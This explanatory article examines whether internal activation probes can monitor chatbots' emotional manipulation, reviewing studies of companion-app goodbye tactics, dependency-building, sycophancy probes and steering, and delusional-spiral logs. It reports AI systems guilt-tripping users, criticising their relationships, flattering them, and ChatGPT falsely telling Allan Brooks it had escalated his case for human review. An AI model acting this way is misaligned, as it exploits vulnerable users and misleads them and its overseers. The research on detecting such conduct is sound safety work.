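# Can internal model features be used to monitor emotional manipulation in live conversations?

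## Emotional manipulation and the internal signals that might reveal it

A chatbot emotionally manipulates a person when it influences them by exploiting their emotions or vulnerabilities and bypassing their judgement. Most tools for detecting this analyze the text of the conversation. Some researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside neural networks, hope to detect it from the numbers a language model computes while it writes. Those numbers might distinguish a manipulative reply from a kind one with less computation than a second model would need to read the text, or when the text alone isn't enough to tell.

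In an experiment reported in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), people chatted with an AI companion called Jessie and then said they were leaving. Jessie answered some of them with a line copied from real companion apps: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The words alone show that this reply is manipulative. "I'll be here whenever you want me" is harder to judge, because it could be ordinary kindness or it could come from a chatbot whose operator has told it to keep people talking. A monitor could also read the numbers the model computes between the user's goodbye and the reply. There are thousands for every word fragment, and they depend on everything earlier in the conversation, including operator instructions that the user never sees.

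### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as covert influence on a person's decisions that targets and exploits weaknesses in how the person decides. In 1996, the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a test that doesn't require manipulation to be hidden. He argued that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards (a belief should be true, an emotion should fit the situation), and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short. By that test, Jessie's plea is manipulative because guilt is not a fitting response to closing an app.

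The plea is hard to explain on the view that manipulation must be covert. Guilt trips are hard to miss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out, yet people commonly count them as manipulation. A defender of the covert view can reply that someone who recognises a guilt trip can weigh it like any other pressure, so the decision is still theirs. That reply is less convincing when a lonely person recognises the guilt trip and stays anyway. Noggle's 2025 "Mistake Account" tries to cover this case too, by counting pressure as manipulative when it gets people to act against their own better judgement.

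A definition can also be too wide. Graphic pictures of smokers' lungs appeal to the emotions, and so does asking someone to imagine being treated the way they treat others, but few people would call either manipulative. Detecting emotional language is therefore not enough to detect manipulation. The definition in the opening sentence leaves out both secrecy and the manipulator's intention, and intention is hard to establish for a language model.

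Three forms matter for chatbots, and each has a harmless neighbour.

Flattery includes sycophantic praise, which is exaggerated praise of the user or their work, and sycophantic agreement, which is echoing a user's claim even though the model would answer differently if asked neutrally. For example, if a user shares a short story with sharp dialogue and a muddled ending, the model can honestly praise the dialogue, but calling the story the best in years would be flattery.

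Dependency-building encourages a user to rely on the chatbot emotionally in ways that weaken their other relationships or discourage them from leaving. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who feels alone and has no one to talk to. A chatbot with a hidden incentive to increase dependence might answer, "I can be the one place you come to". A comforting reply would acknowledge the loneliness and perhaps help the user think of someone to call. One reply is often not enough to tell comfort from dependency-building, since a single supportive reply may be fine even when a long run of replies encouraging withdrawal from other people is not. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that turning to an AI for comfort is not a problem in itself, but becomes overreliance when it is compulsive, exclusive or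 autonomy-reducing. Its categories label what users do, though, and a monitor of the chatbot has to label the chatbot's replies.

Emotional exploitation uses guilt, fear or loneliness to influence someone, as Jessie does. The experiment's control group got a warm reply that used none of these: "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day." The two are hard to tell apart by vocabulary. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) gives "I worry about you..." as an example of grooming through empathy, but friends say it too.

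The forms overlap (Jessie's line also builds dependency), but treating them separately may make them easier to detect. For the related problem of deception, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that a single universal detector raised the area under the curve, a standard accuracy score that runs up to 1, by only 0.032. Matching detectors to specific types of deception raised it by 0.108, though the detectors were chosen with hindsight about which worked best.

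### Activations, directions, probes and features

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through many layers, often several dozen. Each layer takes the current list, mixes in information from earlier tokens and adds the result back to the list. Engineers call this running list the residual stream, and its value at a given layer for a given token is an activation. By the middle layers, the activation at the word "leave" reflects the word itself as well as who is speaking, what the user has just said and what is likely to come next.

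An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space along which some property of the text or behaviour varies. The simplest way to find one is to run the model over many guilt-tripping farewells and many plain ones, average the activations in each pile and subtract:

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{guilt}} - \bar{x}_{\text{plain}}$$

The dot product $v \cdot x$ then measures how far a new activation $x$ lies along that direction.

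A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to predict a label. A linear probe computes $w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the activation and training picks the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that best separate the labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels, that represents each activation using a few active units, called features, from a large set. It is trained to reconstruct the original activation from those few features. Researchers then look at which texts activate a feature and give it a name, such as "pleading", which is their guess at what it represents.

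Steering means adding a direction $v$ to the activations $x$, or removing it, while the model writes: $x' = x + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If adding the guilt direction makes a chatbot plead and removing it produces a polite goodbye, the direction plays some causal part in the behaviour. This check matters because probes and SAEs may recover statistical regularities that the model never uses in its computation, as *Position* (2026) warns. A monitor can still work using only a correlation if the correlation holds in new conversations, but it's harder to be confident that it will.

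### A live monitor, step by step

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes monitoring of this kind at Google DeepMind. The probes are designed to detect cyberattack requests in users' prompts, but the same methods would apply to detecting manipulation in the model's replies.

The model already computes activations to process the text, so the monitor copies them from one fixed layer near the middle. A probe gives each token a score, and the monitor pools these scores into one number for the message or the conversation. The pooling method can determine whether manipulation is detected. Suppose that in a reply of 60 tokens, a plea takes up 12 consecutive tokens that score 4 each, and the other 48 are pleasant chat and score −1 each. The average over the whole reply is 0, which looks harmless, but the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens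 is 4. Taking a maximum stops a long friendly message from diluting one bad sentence, but the longer the conversation, the more likely it is that a harmless passage will score high by chance. Neither method suits dependency-building, where no single sentence may stand out and the monitor would have to add up mild signals over days.

The monitor compares the pooled score with a threshold. Some systems use two thresholds to form a cascade. They pass scores below the lower threshold, flag scores above the upper one, and send the cases in between to a language model that takes more compute to run.

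Finally, the operator has to act on the flag by logging it, having the model write another reply, or telling the user. The prototype in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tells the user. Its notice warns that the chatbot could be manipulative, names the type of pressure in the latest reply, and explains in one sentence how it works. The user can then inspect the flagged language or keep chatting. A false flag does more harm in a notice than in a log, because the notice could tell a grieving person that the comfort they just received was manipulative.

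### Counting the mistakes

Suppose 10 out of 1,000 replies are manipulative, a prevalence of 1%. A detector flags 8 of the 10, along with 20 of the 990 harmless replies. Its false negative rate, the share of manipulative replies it misses, is 20%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless replies it flags, is about 2%. Its precision, the share of flagged replies that are manipulative, is 8 out of 28, or about 29%, and would be lower if manipulation were rarer.

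Research papers usually lead with a different number, the AUROC. This is the chance that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no operator would use, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many positives at a practical threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deception by AI agents, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for a 2% false positive rate, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%.

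Those false positive rates are per neutral turn. At the 2% setting, a harmless 50-turn conversation would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if errors on different turns were independent.

### What a score might be tracking

Even a good score needs interpreting, because at least four different things could push it up.

The feature might track manipulation as a topic in the text. If a user pastes in Jessie's plea and asks whether it's manipulative, the model reads the same words without manipulating anyone. *Position* tested existing deception probes on similar cases, where harmless material looked deceptive: sarcasm, a persona such as a medieval peasant who believes false things, and a deceptive line that the model only had to recite or translate. The probes often produced high false positive rates.

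A score meant to detect manipulation might instead track the user's emotion. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions for emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured them just before the model began its answer. A message from someone who felt terrible about forgetting their mother's birthday raised the "guilty" direction. These directions follow whichever emotion is relevant at the current token and don't keep a lasting record of how the user or the assistant feels. A probe trained on conversations where lonely users get manipulative replies and cheerful users get plain ones could therefore learn to detect lonely users, and would flag conversations where comfort is appropriate.

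A monitor is meant to detect whether the model's reply exploits the person in that context. The operator would most like to know whether the user stayed, changed their mind or came away worse off as a result.

Emotional manipulation takes effect in the user after the model has computed its activations, so the activations don't contain that effect. Two people can react in opposite ways to the same reply, produced by the same activations. In the Jessie experiment, one participant answered the chatbot's neediness with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol", while others stayed to reassure it. Guilt didn't statistically explain why people kept chatting, although some of the chatbot's lines seem designed to produce it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates process harm, the attempt to get around someone's reasoning,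 from outcome harm, which follows if the attempt works. Across its 10,101 participants, the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed. Shen and colleagues applied existing text-based measures of manipulation to 1,035 conversations and found that nearly all had correlations close to zero with how far users' beliefs moved.

When Shen and colleagues asked language models to predict from the transcript how each person's belief had changed, the predictions correlated with the real changes at about 0.4 to 0.5. A probe might predict these changes about as well, and the user's next message would give it further clues, but it would still be predicting the effect rather than measuring it.

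### Why not just read the text?

The plainest argument for monitoring activations is cost. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every interaction with a comparably capable language model could double the cost of running the system, whereas their best activation probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as language-model monitors. Small text classifiers are also cheap, but the ones Srivastav and colleagues trained often flagged harmless replies that shared words or style with manipulative ones, and they failed on topics that weren't in their training data. Only whoever runs the model can save money with probes, because a company that rents a model through an ordinary text interface has no access to its activations.

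Activations may hold distinctions that the words don't show. A model can write "Yes, you're right" whether it would have said so anyway or is giving in to the user. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found that sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise lie along distinct directions, and that steering could strengthen or weaken each without affecting the others. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) includes 27 deception scenarios in which the honest and deceptive versions have the same question and answer, byte for byte, and differ only in the background given in the system prompt (the operator's instructions). A monitor that reads only the question and answer cannot distinguish the two versions.

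A text monitor may be able to detect manipulation if it can also read the system prompt, so a comparison with a probe has to give it that access. Otherwise the probe gets credit for information that was available in plain text. *AgentDecept* raises a similar doubt. Its probe read GLM-4.7-Flash's activations while that model processed transcripts written by Gemini. If activations from a model that didn't write the transcript are enough to detect falsification, the evidence was in the transcript, and the probe was an inexpensive way to read it. That could be very useful, but it only supports the argument that probes cost less to run.

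To justify preferring activations for their accuracy, a probe would have to beat a text monitor given the same conversation and instructions, at the same low false positive rate. The test conversations would have to differ from the training ones and include many hard negatives, harmless cases that closely resemble harmful ones, such as a sincere "I'll miss you", deserved praise, or comfort for someone in real distress. If the reason for using a probe is to save compute, it only has to come close to the text monitor's accuracy, or sort out the easy cases well enough that the text monitor rarely has to run.

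## What records of real chatbot conversations show

Comparing a probe with a text monitor requires test conversations labeled as manipulative or not. Researchers can invent these conversations, but a detector that does well on them may only be good at finding the kinds of manipulation researchers imagined. Since 2025, several groups have studied actual use instead. Some tested companion apps, some collected chat histories from volunteers, and Anthropic ran an automated classifier over conversations with its chatbot, Claude.

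### Goodbyes in companion apps

Jessie's lines came from an audit in which De Freitas and colleagues held 200 short conversations on each of six companion apps, said goodbye after four exchanges and recorded the reply. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each chat, except for the goodbye, which came from a prepared list. Only the apps' replies were real, though the paper describes these as 1,200 real farewells.

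Two of the researchers then sorted the replies and judged 374 of the 1,000 from five of the apps (37.4%) to be manipulative. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none, so the share across all 1,200 replies was 31%. Among the other five, the share was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Precision falls as the behaviour gets rarer, so the same detector would have higher precision on PolyBuzz than on Chai.

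The team ran an experiment with 1,161 people to test whether such replies work, and registered its analysis plan in advance. Participants chatted with Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and got either a plain farewell or one that used a tactic from the audit. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Tactic | From Jessie's line in the experiment | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time spent after the goodbye |
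|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Pressing for an answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Restraining the user, in words | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds |
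| Ignoring the goodbye | (not in the experiment) | 3% | |
| Plain farewell, for comparison | "Goodbye and take care" | | 16 seconds |

Some replies used more than one tactic, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

Every tactic kept people chatting longer than the plain farewell did. The most effective was a message that Jessie had one more thing to say, which has hardly any emotion in it. People who read it sent 3.6 further messages on average, compared with 0.23 after the plain farewell. In a sample of the conversations that continued, 4% of these people objected, compared with about a third of those whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm. A detector trained on pleading and possessiveness would catch the replies that users already find creepy, but could miss the most effective one.

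A chatbot's "one more thing" plays on curiosity, so it's debatable whether it is emotional manipulation. De Freitas and colleagues count it because it comes just after the user says they're leaving. The same sentence would be harmless in the middle of a chat, so a monitor would have to consider the user's goodbye as well as the chatbot's reply.

Time on the app would make a poor training label. Of the people who kept writing, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% replied politely. Anger led people to send more messages but not to stay longer, and enjoyment did not explain why people kept writing. A detector trained to predict engagement would count angry replies as successful manipulation.

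Most conversations don't include a goodbye, so an operator who ran the monitor only at goodbyes to save money would leave most of them unchecked. De Freitas and colleagues found an explicit farewell in 11.5% of 20,810 real conversations with Flourish and 23.2% of 2,650 with the older chatbot Cleverbot. Long conversations were more likely to include one, so this approach would at least check the most involved users most often.

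### Months with a companion

An audit that starts each conversation from scratch can't find anything that builds up across conversations. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, and 13 of them also shared chat excerpts. Several had used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok rather than a companion app.

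Companions often asked users for care. One participant told his companion he was tired of studying and asked how it was. It answered that his tiredness had made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. Another companion kept asking its user whether she really loved it, even after she swore she did. She came to think it might need companionship more than she did.

Others criticized the user's relationships with other people. When one woman's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion told her they might not understand what it meant to her, and promised to stay by her side. Another companion sent notifications while its user was visiting her boyfriend, asking why she was with him and adding "I could be better". In the worst case, a companion threatened to kill itself when the user wanted to break up. Someone had based that companion on a mentally ill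 character from a book, so the model may have been following its role. Even so, the user was so frightened that she is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

Some of the excerpts would be hard for anyone to label. A student told her Replika companion that she'd like to go out and talk to people. It replied that she should, then added, "But until then, you always have me." A monitor that scored the whole reply could reasonably label it either healthy encouragement or dependency-building. The companions also ended nearly every turn with a question, which keeps a conversation going, but people also ask questions out of ordinary interest.

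A sample of sixteen people, some of whom had posted publicly about their relationships, can show that these behaviours exist but not how common they are. Nguyen and colleagues studied a larger sample of 114 Replika and Character.AI chat histories from 110 adults. They found at least one sign of emotional overreliance in 63.2% of the histories but in only 9.8% of the users' turns, and five histories contained 61% of the turns with such signs. Harm that was visible in the text and linked to the AI appeared in 12 histories (10.5%).

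The 63% figure is less alarming than it sounds because the categories behind it are broad. The most common sign, treating the AI as a genuine companion, includes a user asking it for a story about its life as a spy. The harm category includes negative emotions such as frustration with the AI's answers. The researchers had also removed by hand 41 histories that consisted only of roleplay, but a live monitor would have to handle such conversations.

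Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether three openly available language models could find the 14 signs by reading the text. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that were correct with the share of true cases caught, and has a maximum of 1. For 12 of the signs, the best setup scored at least 0.70, including 0.70 for treating the AI as a genuine companion and 0.957 for claims that only the AI could meet the user's needs.

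These scores are probably higher than a live system would get. The researchers picked the best of many setups for each sign using the same data that produced the scores, and the models were given up to five turns after the one they were judging, which a live monitor wouldn't have. One in five test examples was positive, whereas claims of exclusivity occurred 16 times in 12,726 user turns, or about once in 800. The detectors also failed completely to detect users saying they no longer needed to talk to other people. The test had only five examples of this, but it's one of the clearest signs that a chatbot is replacing someone's other relationships.

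### Logs from people who came to harm

The most serious cases are in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study of logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of them were members of a support group. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. The team defined 28 codes for user and chatbot behaviors and used a Gemini model to check every message for them.

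The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and in 37.5% they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. The paper puts the share of chatbot messages with any kind of sycophancy at over 70% in one place and over 80% in another. That total is hard to interpret because it includes messages that restate what the user has said, which make up 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. Therapists deliberately restate what their clients say, so a monitor that treated restating as a warning sign would flag many supportive conversations.

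Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot sent it. This could mean that romance keeps people talking, or that people who are already absorbed are more likely to become romantic. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbots were also far more likely than usual to express it themselves. A probe trained on these logs might therefore learn to detect users' romantic feelings instead of exploitation by the chatbot.

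The study has no comparison group. The team left out logs that showed no signs of delusion, and they didn't apply their codes to people who had used chatbots without trouble. Designers of a monitor would need to know whether chatbots rarely claim to be sentient in ordinary companion chats, or often do so and most people dismiss the claims. Moore and colleagues say their codes describe what happened to these participants and aren't meant to distinguish delusional conversations from others.

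Logs like these can still make good test material. *DelusionEval* (2026) has language models write the next reply in 589 real conversation histories from 18 people who reported harm. It points out that general collections of chat logs don't capture the long conversations of vulnerable people. Researchers could run a probe on an open model while it continues histories like those in *DelusionEval*, which would test the probe deep into a real conversation instead of on a made-up opening.

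### How common it is in ordinary use

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) has the largest count for everyday conversations. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, people wanted advice on what to do in their own lives. The company then used an automated grader, so that staff didn't have to read private chats, to judge whether Claude had been sycophantic. Claude counted as sycophantic if it gave in when challenged, praised ideas more than they deserved, or told people what they wanted to hear.

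It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality, but relationships produced the most cases because people ask about them more often. In a typical failure, the chatbot agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side.

Nine percent of 38,000 is about 3,400 conversations, or roughly one in 190 of the whole filtered sample. The true rate of sycophancy is probably higher, because this count leaves out flattery outside personal guidance, such as in comments on someone's novel. But most sycophancy isn't emotional manipulation, and guilt-tripping or dependency-building on a general assistant might be much rarer.

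Santa Clara University quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, cautioning that AI companies tend to publish analyses that reflect well on them. In this analysis, the grader was itself a Claude model, and staff checked only a small subset of its grades. However, the analysis also reported a rate of 38% on spirituality, which does not obviously reflect well on the company.

When users pushed back, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations, twice the rate without pushback. These conversations are useful for building a detector because they contain the model's answers before and after the pushback. In one case, a user asked whether their texts were clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed its answer when the user objected. A text monitor could spot the reversal by comparing the two answers. It would still have to judge whether the user had made a good point, and a signal from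 inside the model might help with that.

Anthropic used the findings for training instead of live alerts. It turned the common kinds of pushback into practice scenarios for the next model, Claude Opus 4.7. In a test that started from real conversations that had gone wrong, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Other things had changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't claim to know how much of the drop came from the scenarios. A detector that makes too many mistakes to interrupt conversations may still be accurate enough to help find problems to fix through training.

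### The Allan Brooks transcript

In May 2025 ChatGPT persuaded a man named Allan Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. The episode lasted nearly a month, and the transcript is over a million words long. Adler (2025) analysed the transcript with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*.

Adler ran text classifiers over part of the transcript. Futurism reported that OpenAI had developed them and released them publicly as part of research with MIT. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* reports that, in a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers found "unwavering agreement" with Brooks in more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages and affirmation of his uniqueness in more than 90%. Fortune (2025) quotes Adler as saying that OpenAI therefore had classifiers capable of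 detecting the behaviour. It's unclear whether the company was running them on live conversations at the time.

If a text classifier flags nearly every message, a more sensitive detector can add little. OpenAI also didn't need a classifier to learn about this case, because Brooks wrote to its support team, described a severe psychological impact and offered the full transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. ChatGPT had also told him that it had escalated the conversation for human review, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot do this. Better detection would not have changed any of this unless someone had been responsible for acting on it.

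The percentages are weaker evidence for the classifiers than they look, because Adler applied them to a conversation he already knew had gone wrong. How often they flag harmless conversations matters just as much for live use, and many harmless messages, such as birthday greetings, affirm someone's uniqueness. If the classifiers usually flagged 40% of messages, one flag would mean little, but a conversation in which they flagged more than 85% for weeks would still stand out.

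A cheap activation probe would help if the obstacle was the cost of running a classifier on every message, but not if the obstacle was that nobody had decided how to respond to a flag.

### Who can label it, and over what period

Any detector also depends on people agreeing about what it should detect. Researchers measure agreement with statistics on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In the farewell audit, agreement between the two coders was at least 0.91 for every app. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the median across categories was 0.76. For the Stanford logs, agreement was 0.61 among the human labellers and 0.57 between Gemini and the human majority.

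The comparison is rough because the statistics aren't identical, but the order makes sense. A reply to a goodbye is short, and the user has just said what they want. The two coders also devised the categories together and analysed only the replies on which they agreed. Deciding whether a chatbot has inflated someone's sense of importance takes more judgement, so reasonable people will differ.

Only language models can label hundreds of thousands of messages, and their accuracy varies by category. Gemini marked 133 messages in the Stanford logs as users expressing violent thoughts, and the researchers confirmed 82 of them. Its agreement with people on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its own abilities was 0.08, barely better than chance. A probe trained on such labels would learn the mistakes too, and testing it against more labels from the same model wouldn't reveal them. Moore and colleagues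 recommend their tool only for broad statistics or for choosing messages for people to check.

The labellers in the Stanford study also had little context, since they judged each message with only the three before it. The participants averaged about 250 conversations each, and the median conversation was only 14 messages long. A monitor that keeps no memory between conversations would therefore miss most of what happened to these people. Donated histories are often short too. Among the 63 people in Nguyen and colleagues' study whose files had usable dates, the median history covered under three hours, although the average was 92 days.

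One of the people in that study treated her companion, Alaric, as a romantic partner. After it expressed support and admiration for her, she wrote that she felt guilty for not making more time for it. Those messages contained no guilt-tripping for a detector to flag. She also credited Alaric with helping to keep her alive, and it had encouraged her to see a doctor if her health got worse. Anyone labelling the relationship as harmful or harmless would have to weigh all of this without knowing how she was doing outside the conversations.

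## Laboratory probes for flattery and undue agreement

Researchers who build probes for sycophancy mostly start with questions that have one right answer, such as 18 − 12, rather than relationships like the one with Alaric, because anyone can then tell whether a model has given in to the user. Probes do very well on these questions, but it's much less clear how they would do with a lonely user or someone who has just described a fight with a friend.

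### Difference in means

The simplest probe uses the subtraction of averages described earlier. Written out in full, it is

$$w = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation for example $x$, $D^+$ is the set of examples that show the behaviour and $D^-$ is the set that don't. A new activation $h$ scores $w \cdot h$, as before, and a natural threshold is the score of the point halfway between the two averages.

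Suppose activations have only two dimensions, and flattering replies average (3, 1) while neutral replies average (1, 1). The direction is the difference between these averages, (2, 0). The halfway point is (2, 1), which scores 2 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 4, so the threshold is 4. A new reply with activation (2.5, 4) scores 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 4 = 5, so the probe flags it.

The second number in that activation, 4, does not affect the score, even though it is far from the average of 1 in both sets. The new reply might be in a language or on a topic missing from the training data, and the score would not show this. The method also picks up any accidental difference between the two sets. For example, if the flattering examples were longer on average, $w$ would partly measure length.

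### Agreement and praise have different directions

Vennemeyer and colleagues used this method to ask whether sycophancy is one thing inside a model or several. They distinguished sycophantic agreement, in which the model agrees with a user's false claim, from genuine agreement, in which the claim is true. For example, a model that answers 5 after a user says that 18 − 12 = 5 is agreeing sycophantically. Flattery such as "You are brilliant" counts as sycophantic praise, whatever answer the model gives with it.

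A model can give a wrong answer because it can't subtract, rather than because it is sycophantic. The researchers therefore kept a question only if the model could reliably answer it when asked neutrally. The model had to answer correctly in at least 80% of 50 attempts and assign the correct answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the next most likely answer.

Their data consisted of simple arithmetic and eight sets of factual statements, such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means. They varied the correctness of the user's claim and the presence of praise independently, so that neither could predict the other. They also included phrases meant to mislead a probe that responds only to positive words. For example, "perfectly adequate" doesn't count as praise, but "terribly effective" does.

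The directions separated sycophantic from genuine agreement with an AUROC above 0.97 in the middle layers (20 to 30) of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba. The AUROC was only about 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15, because the model mostly distinguishes agreement from disagreement there. Praise was separable by layer 8.

The angles between the directions are consistent with this. Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The similarity between the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement was about 0.99 in the early layers, fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, and then rose somewhat. The praise direction's similarity to each of the other two stayed below 0.2 at every layer.

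"Near-perfect" separation still leaves errors that would matter in live use. In the late layers of Llama 3.3 70B, the classification mislabeled 5.8% of genuine agreements as sycophantic and missed 7.5% of the sycophantic ones. People are often right about simple facts, so a monitor with that error rate would flag many correct answers.

The researchers then steered the models with each direction. In Qwen3-30B, the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the largest change in another behaviour averaged 1.0 point. Steering was less selective in Llama 3.1 8B, where the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points but also changed a form of agreement by 7.9 points. The same pattern of angles appeared in four other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

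The effects were smaller on harder material. On questions about popular misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation 49.8% of the time, and steering moved that figure by 3 to 5 percentage points. In a test where users pressed a false assumption over several turns, steering made the model give in about a quarter of a turn earlier. Steering genuine agreement had much less effect on when the model gave in, but almost as much effect on how often it changed its position. Both tests measured the effects of steering, so they don't show that a probe can detect sycophancy in a long conversation.

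The detection scores also call for caution. Without steering, the model almost never gave in on the filtered questions. The researchers constructed the sycophantic replies, and the probe used the activations of a model reading them. These activations may differ from those of a model that gives in on its own.

In this data, sycophantic agreement is always false and genuine agreement is always true. A direction that tracked whether the last statement was false would therefore separate the two just as well, and Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty. The distinction between sycophancy and falsehood matters in emotional conversations, because a chatbot may side with a user against their friend without saying anything that can be checked.

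The results also depend on where in a reply the researchers read the activations. They read them at the very end, where the average AUROC in Llama 3.3 70B was 0.98. Two tokens earlier it was 0.62. The replies are so short that the model may not have finished stating its answer by then, so the signal could well last longer in ordinary conversation. But an operator couldn't assume that a probe built at the final token works on every token of a reply, and a monitor that pools scores would use it that way.

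### What a single score can miss

The directions for praise and undue agreement are almost at right angles, so a probe for one detects little of the other. If the first number in the two-dimensional example tracks praise and the second tracks undue agreement, a reply that endorses a terrible plan without a compliment might have the activation (1, 9). The praise probe would give it a score of 2, the same as the average neutral reply. A company could train a "sycophancy" probe on agreement, get an excellent AUROC when testing it on agreement, and not realize that it misses flattery.

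Mixing the two behaviours in the training data helps, but the probe can then miss some flattery. Suppose replies with undue agreement average (1, 3) and make up half of the positive examples. The positive average becomes (2, 2), the direction becomes (1, 1) and the threshold becomes 3. The average flattering reply scores 4, so the probe still flags it. But a flattering reply at (2.5, 0.3), which the praise probe would have flagged with a score of 5, now scores 2.8 and is missed. Two separate probes would avoid this with almost no extra computation.

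Detecting undue agreement may require more than one probe. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. In each conversation, the model had corrected a false claim or declined to take a side, and the user then pushed back. The models wrote the next reply themselves, and GPT-5 labelled it. A human labeller agreed with 88% of the labels in a sample.

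Probes trained and tested on the same kind of sycophancy had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98. A probe trained on facts and tested on opinions reached 0.91 in Gemma 3 12B but only 0.61 in Llama 3.1 8B. Opinions are closer to what people discuss with a companion, so in the Llama model a probe trained only on facts would do little better than guessing in those conversations. Training on both kinds raised the score to 0.92, which is encouraging, but this only helps with kinds of sycophancy that are included in the training data.

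### Giving in after "are you sure?"

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied models that abandon a correct answer when a user doubts it. They asked Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which models often answer incorrectly. After each answer, the user politely objected with words such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma abandoned a correct answer on 21% of the questions and kept one on 31%. On another 11% it corrected a mistake, so a monitor should not flag every change of mind.

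The researchers tested which parts of the model carry the signal. Within each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token on its own. A probe on Gemma's residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15, and one on the MLPs reached 97.3% at around layer 10. When the researchers probed each attention head separately, only a few heads gave accurate results, mostly in the middle layers. Those heads attended mostly to the user's objection and the model's own apology.

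The residual stream already gives 99.6% accuracy, so the figures don't support the impression from the title that the heads are the place to put a monitor. The heads stood out for steering, because changing them reduced sycophancy much more than changing the other parts did.

The attention to apologies raises the question of whether the probe needs any information beyond the text. "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies" is a fairly good clue that a model is about to give in, but it isn't proof. In one example from the steered model, Gemma wrote almost exactly this and then repeated its correct answer. A useful test of a probe would include many replies in which the model apologises without giving in.

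Genadi and colleagues also examined whether these probes only detect falsehood. They compared their sycophancy direction with a "truthful" direction from earlier work and found an average cosine similarity of −0.22 in the attention heads. If sycophancy were just the opposite of truthfulness, the similarity would be near −1. So at least in Gemma, the probe seems to detect something besides whether the answer is wrong.

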